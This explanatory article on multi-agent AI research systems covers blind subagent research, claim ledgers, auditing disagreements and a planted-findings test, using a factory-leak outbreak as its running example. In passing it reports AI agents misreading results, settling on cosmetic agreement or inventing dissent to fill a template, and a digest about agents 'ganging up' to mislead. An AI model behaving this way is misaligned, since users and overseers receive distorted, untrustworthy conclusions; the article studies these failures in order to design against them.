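| 5. Checks | The integrator sends the decisive conflicts back to the sources | Tested on AI agents |
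| 6. Printed dissent | The answer gives unresolved dissent beside the conclusion | Untested, though intelligence agencies have long done it |

"Tested" here means that someone ran an experiment. The results were not all favourable.

### Blind research

The user asks whether the factory leak caused the illness. The integrator rewords this as "find out what could have caused the illness", so that no subagent starts from a guess. It also asks all five subagents to report any dates, places and quantities they find. No subagent sees another's findings before it files its own report.

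Separation protects against early agreement, which *The New Science of Managing Agents* (Lattimer, Chong and colleagues, 2026) calls settling into an "idea basin". The paper proposes a field, Agent Management Science, that would study how to organise and oversee AI agents, taking hypotheses from research on human organisations. Its example is a phased system for research-level mathematics that explores alternative lines of reasoning and has a team check each promising answer. On 23 of the hardest problems in the ArXivMath set, independent agents solved 35%, a team of four solved 57%, and the phased system solved 78%, all using GPT-6.1 Sol.

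Those rates correspond to 8, 13 and 18 problems. The gap between 8 and 18 is unlikely to be luck, but the gap between 13 and 18 could be. Even if the phased organisation solved every problem the team of four did plus five more, chance alone would produce a split that lopsided about 6% of the time. The comparison is also between whole organisations, so it doesn't show how much any one phase contributed. In addition, a proof is easier to check than the cause of an outbreak.

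Agents can be less effective when they can't see each other's work. In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026), agents that shared a directory of notes matched the success rate of four times as many independent agents on ARC-AGI-3, a test of solving unfamiliar problems. But independent agents could do better when computation was limited or when there was no clear measure of progress. An outbreak investigation has no score to show whether the agents are getting closer to the truth, so having them work independently in the first round seems the better choice.

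Running the subagents on different models may preserve more disagreement. Sela (2026), in *Preserving Disagreement*, had seven agents with assigned values, such as safety or efficiency, read a debate and rank three policy options. When all seven ran on the same model, about 5.6 of them on average put the same option first in a case about child welfare. With seven different models, the number fell to 4.5. In a case about housing it fell from 4.5 to 3.4. (Sela reports these results as an index of concentration, which fell from 70.9% to 46.1% and from 46.0% to 22.9%.)

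These were small models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the questions had no correct answer. Sela cites earlier research in which mixing models did not reduce convergence on questions with a correct answer. *Self-Organizing Agent Teams Learn to Reason Together* (Pappu, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on such questions. A team of three different models averaged 66.7% on mathematics and physics, compared with 56.0% for three copies of one model that followed the same procedures. On knowledge and logic, the mixed team led by only 72.8% to 70.9%. So a mixed team is worth trying, but a developer can't count on it to supply dissent.

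### The report template

Three of the five reports might look like this:

| Field | Subagent B | Subagent D | Subagent E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main claim | The leak caused the illness | The leak did not cause it | The leak may have caused it |
| Source read | Newspaper article | Results of local water tests, which found no contamination | Remark by a health worker that several patients live near the factory |
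| Original source | Press release | Laboratory | Health worker |
| Likelihood that the leak is to blame | 75% | 20% | 60% |
| Confidence in the evidence | Low: the article cites no tests | Moderate: real measurements, but from unnamed wells | Low: one remark |
| Best alternative | A virus | The samples missed the contaminated wells | The health worker meant last year's outbreak |
| Dates, places, quantities | The chemical escaped on a Tuesday | Samples taken on the Friday after the leak | The first patient fell ill on the Monday before the leak |

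All three subagents started from even odds, so B's 75% means its evidence multiplies the odds by 3. D's evidence multiplies them by 1/4 and E's by 1.5. The integrator needs to know the subagents' starting odds, or it will count the prior more than once.

The template records likelihood and confidence separately, as the US intelligence standard does, because a new test should change a 50% estimate based on almost no evidence much more than one based on good evidence for both sides. Agents without special training in reporting confidence usually overstate it. Developers can correct the figures if they have a record of the agents' past answers; otherwise, they should treat the figures as a rough ranking.

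The last row of the template is for facts whose importance a subagent can't judge, such as the day of the leak.

A fixed format may also suit how agents currently work together. According to Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), they cooperate efficiently when they can treat one another as tools with well-defined inputs and outputs, but struggle when they must treat one another as independent peers.

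### The claim ledger

An agent then opens the cited sources, follows their attributions back as far as it can, and enters each claim under its original source:

| Original source | Claim | Found by | Effect on the odds that the leak is to blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press release | The leak caused the illness | A, B, C | × 3 |
| Water laboratory | No contamination | D | × 1/4 |
| Health worker | Several patients live near the factory | E | × 1.5 |
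| Health worker | The first patient fell ill on the Monday | E | None by itself |
| Newspaper's own reporting | The chemical escaped on the Tuesday | B | None by itself |

The ledger groups claims rather than reports. B repeats the press release on the cause of the illness, but its newspaper established the date of the leak independently. An integrator that discarded B's report as a copy would lose the date. The ledger also shows that both of E's claims come from the same health worker, so if the health worker was thinking of last year, both are wrong.

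With the same 20% prior as in the earlier examples, these factors give odds of about 0.28, or a probability of 22%, before anyone compares the dates. If the agent can't trace a source, it should enter "unknown", and the integrator can calculate the answer with and without the suspected copies.

By far the largest ledger that AI agents have kept comes from a twelve-week study that *No. 036* (Torres, 2026) attributes to Schmidgall, Ahmad and 41 co-authors. The study's 936 agents, run by 35 human laboratories, wrote 936 papers on a shared server, mostly about small language models. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes how the agents linked 1.92 million reported numbers to the output files behind them. Other agents recomputed headline findings from those files and reproduced every claim they tested.

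The agents were much worse at interpreting the numbers. Of 552 abstracts that reported no significant effect, 68% treated this as proof that there was no effect. Some agents plotted thousands of error messages from an overloaded server as a "collapse" in a model's ability to improve itself. A ledger would likewise show that the laboratory wrote "none detected", but the inference that the leak did not cause the illness needs a separate check.

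In a blinded comparison with human preprints, two AI judges rated the agents' papers higher for rigour and for claims that matched the evidence. The agents' overall advantage came entirely from one laboratory, which used a structured procedure for replicating results. Papers from the other 34 laboratories did not differ significantly from the human preprints. This suggests the procedure mattered more than the number of agents, although that laboratory may have differed in other ways.

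### Listing and checking disagreements

Before it writes anything for the user, the integrator goes through the ledger and lists the claims that can't all be true, or that pull the answer in opposite directions. In the factory leak there are two conflicts:

- The press release blames the leak, but the water tests found no contamination.
- The first patient fell ill on the Monday, but the chemical escaped on the Tuesday.

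No subagent disagreed with another about dates. The conflict appears only once both dates are in the same table.

A conflict is decisive if settling it could change the answer. If D's samples came from the wrong wells, the factor of 1/4 no longer applies and the probability rises from 22% to 53%. If the dates are right, the leak can be the cause only if the first patient had an unrelated illness. Suppose a first case before the leak is five times as likely if the leak is not the cause as if it is. The odds then fall to 0.28 × 1/5 ≈ 0.06, a probability of about 5%. Both conflicts are worth checking, but the remark about where the patients live is not, because without it the probability would fall only from 22% to 16%.

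Pappu and colleagues tested something similar. They had one model in each team study the team's past failures and propose better ways of working, and the team kept up to ten strategies that did well on practice problems. In one strategy for science questions, the agents write down their unresolved disagreements when they form a provisional view. An auditor then compares that view with the agents' first answers and brings back any well-supported claim the team overlooked, and the team decides on each claim before anyone writes the answer. In a strategy for mathematics, two agents independently check a third agent's disputed reasoning without its involvement.

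The science team scored 80.0% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, compared with 72.7% for its best member alone. This result reflects all the strategies together, so it is weak evidence about the auditor in particular. The team produced at least one correct solution for 94% of the questions, but failed to select it for 14% of the questions. Across eight sets of questions, teams improved more where a panel of other models was better at telling right reasoning from wrong (a rank correlation of 0.90). Listing disagreements will probably help less on a question such as the cause of an outbreak, where good and bad reasoning can look alike.

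Rereading the reports is a poor substitute for opening the sources. The agents in the 936-agent study founded a journal whose referees read only the text of each draft. The referees caught the flaw in 11 of 16 broken drafts, but they raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions because these disclosed the limitation. An objection was therefore only 1.1 times as likely for a broken draft as for a corrected one, so it was almost no evidence that a draft was broken.

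A guest editor turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into scripts and ran them on the papers' data. Of the 156 criticisms marked as major, 77 overturned the paper's main conclusion, compared with 24 of the 120 minor ones. An editor who tested only the major criticisms would have run 57% of the scripts and found 76% of the criticisms that overturned a main conclusion. That is a reasonable tradeoff for an integrator with limited resources, though it would miss the other 24.

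The way the integrator words its request matters too. Sela tried three versions of the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see feedback from the others and revise their answers. All three failed:

- Agents that read critiques from all the others fled to whichever option nobody had criticised, typically one that no agent had supported at first.
- Agents that read a critique only from an agent with opposing values either kept their position entirely or gave it up entirely. Often one counter-argument was enough to make them give in.
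- Agents that reread their own reasoning and looked for inconsistencies never changed a vote in ten runs.

Larger models may react less crudely, but a factual question is still safer. The integrator should ask D which wells the samples came from, without mentioning that three other subagents disagree. For the dates, it should send a fresh subagent, on a different model if possible, to look for hospital and factory records. Torres summarises a first-hand account of a protein design competition in which a separate reviewing agent helped but still let errors through because it shared the other agents' assumptions.

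Software should enforce the order of these steps, since an agent can easily skip an instruction in a prompt. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that had to place a group food order for several people. Blocking them from ordering until they had read their messages fixed more failed orders than rerunning the task did. A developer could likewise block the integrator from starting the answer until it has filed a list of disagreements and a result for each decisive disagreement.

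### The answer the user reads

Suppose the hospital's records confirm the Monday and the factory's log confirms the Tuesday, but the laboratory does not reply about the wells. A plain synthesis of the five original reports would probably have looked like this:

> The factory leak probably caused the illness. Three of five investigations attributed it to the leak and another found signs of a link, although tests of the local water found no contamination.

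The design would lead to something like this:

> The leak is very unlikely to have caused the illness (about 5%). Hospital records show that the first patient fell ill on Monday, and the factory's log dates the leak to Tuesday. Tests also found no contamination in the local water. Confidence in this evidence is moderate, because the laboratory has not said which wells it sampled. Three of the five subagents disagreed and blamed the leak, but all three relied on one press release, which cites no tests. They could still be right if the first patient had an unrelated illness. Testing that patient for the chemical would help settle this.

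The second answer is more than three times as long. It puts the doubt about the wells beside the claim it affects and gives the strongest reason the answer could be wrong. A reader who knows that the first patient had food poisoning can see at once that the conclusion needs to be rechecked.

If the integrator had found no decisive conflict, a report this long would be hard to justify. The integrator could then give the conclusion in a sentence or two and leave the ledger in an attachment.

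Weighting subagents by the quality of their reasoning can make dissent more visible or less. Sela had a stronger model score how well each agent's reasoning fitted its assigned values. In the child welfare case, the weights brought out minority views, and the concentration index fell from 46.1% to 40.8%. In the housing case, the agents with the highest scores happened to agree with one another, and the index rose from 22.9% to 26.6%. Sela recommends reporting the result with and without weights, and the same practice would suit an integrator that ranks its reports.

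### One agent instead of many

Much of this design makes up for information lost in the handoff. A developer could instead remove the handoff by giving the whole question to one agent. In the factory leak example, that agent would read the press release, the newspaper and the website in one context and could easily notice that they share a claim. It would also see both dates, and it would retain its doubt about what the health worker meant without needing a template to pass it on.

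Many companies had built one subagent for each team or type of problem, with an integrator on top. In October, Anthropic's *Building agents* (2026) advised them to fold most of these into a single agent that sees short descriptions of its instructions and tools and loads the full versions only when it needs them. In comparisons at several companies, such an agent frequently beat both a team of subagents and a single agent with one enormous prompt on quality, often at lower cost and with less delay. The Japanese version, *エージェントの構築* (2026), reports that the single agent ran about twice as fast as the multi-agent system in one customer's comparison. It also gives the main argument for using a single agent in research, which is that an agent that has seen the results of every step can connect them, and so produces better insights than one that receives a series of summaries.

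Cornelißen (2026) notes in *Anthropic rät von Subagenten-Wildwuchs ab* that Anthropic doesn't name these customers, and lists invoices, shipping and returns as typical subjects for the subagents. Systems that handle such subjects need consistent answers more than independent judgments, so the results may not carry over to research.

Other experiments do support the single agent on harder questions. A single agent with all the facts did far better on HiddenBench than a group that had to share them. *你的AI可能“抱团”骗你？*, a Chinese digest by 冷眸 (2026) of Anthropic's multi-agent experiments, reports the same pattern, with groups reaching at most about 85%, below a single agent that had all the facts. Pappu and colleagues had one model play every role in their procedures in turn, with about the same total computation as the team. It scored 72.1% on knowledge and logic, close to the team's 72.8%, but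 fell further behind on mathematics and physics (58.7% against 66.7%). A developer may therefore not need several agents to benefit from listing and auditing disagreements.

One agent is probably the better choice when the sources fit comfortably into its context and each step depends on the one before. If each of the five subagents on the factory leak uses 30,000 tokens, the total is 150,000, which would have fitted even into the 200,000-token context of 2025. A hundred such subagents would use 3 million. The practical limit comes earlier, because everything the agent reads stays in its context. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* (2026) explains that this slows responses and raises costs. Once the context is full, the system has to summarise or drop earlier material, and doubts can be lost much as they are at a handoff.

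The bigger loss is independence. If a single agent reads the press release first, it may interpret everything else through that account, and no other agent has formed a view without reading it. If the agent misreads a laboratory's abbreviation, no second agent has read it separately and could catch the error. The agent can write down objections to its own conclusion, but they don't count as separate evidence.

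Breadth also suffers. *No. 032* (Torres, 2026) describes a study of brain-cell data in which thousands of parallel agents each analysed one part. In a blind comparison, experts preferred the parallel agents' interpretations to a single agent's. Very large teams also do well where a computer can check the result. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) reports that 1,000 agents with a shared database reproduced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Computers can check formal proofs line by line, so a team working on one has much less need for an integrator that weighs conflicting reports.

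Anthropic still recommends subagents for verification and for parallel work that needs fresh contexts, and uses them in its own research system. This suggests a compromise for questions of moderate size. One agent does the research and keeps the ledger, then a fresh subagent that hasn't seen the draft checks the decisive claims against the sources. This keeps most of the single agent's overview and adds a second reading where an error would do the most harm. It doesn't help with sources the first agent never found.

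### What the design costs

Most of the extra tokens go into the checks, and the longer reports add very little by comparison. If five subagents use 30,000 tokens each, two more investigations of the same size add 40%. The design also starts with several subagents, which is already expensive, and *Build an orchestration mode*, in Anthropic's documentation, advises developers to reserve such systems for work that justifies the cost. Text-only review is far cheaper. The agents' journal got 1,408 reviews for $52.65, or less than 4 cents each, but most were of a kind that could barely distinguish a broken draft from a corrected one.

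Because readers have limited attention, the integrator should show them only the dissents that add new evidence or could change what they do, and leave the rest in the ledger.

The integrator may also penalize honest subagents. The journal's referees objected to openly disclosed weaknesses almost as often as to hidden ones. An integrator with the same habit would trust a subagent less if it admitted that its samples came from unnamed wells than if it left this out. A developer can reduce the problem by having the integrator treat an empty doubt field as missing information rather than as a sign of strength.

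Every report has a field for the best alternative, and a model will nearly always fill it, so the pipeline also risks producing dissent on demand. *Beyond Self-Critique* (2026) describes debate between copies of one model as "self-critique with theatrics", in which the agents drift towards cosmetic agreement. A mandatory field for objections could similarly produce cosmetic disagreement. The template should therefore allow "none found", and the integrator should count an alternative as dissent only if a subagent prefers it. The paper's own system stops checking when its assessment of the evidence has stabilised, rather than relying on a model's stated confidence. An integrator could likewise stop when another check no longer changes the ledger.

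The design may also soon become obsolete. In *The Dot and the Swarm*, Mollick (2026) had expected that people would need to organise teams of agents carefully, as they do companies, but now thinks this was wrong because AI can learn to organise work too. Pappu and colleagues' results partly support this, since a model worked out the auditor's role by itself from 25 practice questions, but it could do so only because those questions had known answers. A system that learns from users' ratings might learn that users rate confident answers without any dissent more highly. Even if an AI organises the agents, developers still need a way to measure whether doubts and dissents are preserved.

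### A test with planted findings

Any developer can run such a test. It needs a question about an invented town or company, so that the models can't answer from memory, and a fixed set of documents that the subagents search instead of the web. The developer then plants three things:

| Planted item | Example | The system passes if |
|---|---|---|
| A true minority finding | A hospital record, in one subagent's documents only, shows that the first patient fell ill before the leak | the answer gives the fact and changes its conclusion accordingly |
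| A false dissent | One subagent receives water tests from a different town with a similar name, and they contradict the correct conclusion | the answer keeps the correct conclusion, and gives the dissent's weak basis if it mentions the dissent |
| A duplicated source | Three outlets reword one press release | the answer gives about the same probability as in a run with one outlet |

It's best to plant one item at a time and run the pipeline many times for each. The true finding and the false dissent should look equally convincing in the subagents' reports, so that the integrator can tell them apart only by checking the sources.

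A system could pass the test for true findings simply by believing every lone subagent. The false dissent guards against this. A useful score is

(share of true findings adopted) − (share of false dissents adopted).

A system that adopts 80% of the true findings and 30% of the false dissents scores 50 points. One that always believes the lone subagent scores 0, as does one that always ignores it. Counting both errors matters because simple adjustments tend to trade one for the other. According to 冷眸's digest, making agents more sceptical suppressed correct dissent, while keeping them open made them easier to manipulate.

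For the duplicated source, the score is the change in the stated probability. If the pipeline assigns the factory leak a probability of 16% when one outlet reports it and 63% when three outlets repeat the same source, double counting has added 47 percentage points.

The developer should look for each item in the reports and the ledger as well as in the answer. Suppose that in 50 runs the hospital record appears in 45 reports, 44 ledgers and 20 answers. Most of the loss then happens when the integrator writes the answer, so better subagents would hardly help. If the record appears in only 15 reports, the template or the instructions need work. With 50 runs, the share of runs in which an item appears has a typical error of up to 7 percentage points, so a difference of less than about 20 points between two designs could easily be chance.

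Some runs should have nothing planted, with documents that agree and support one clear conclusion. If many of these runs still produce an answer that includes a dissent, the subagents are inventing disagreement to fill the template.
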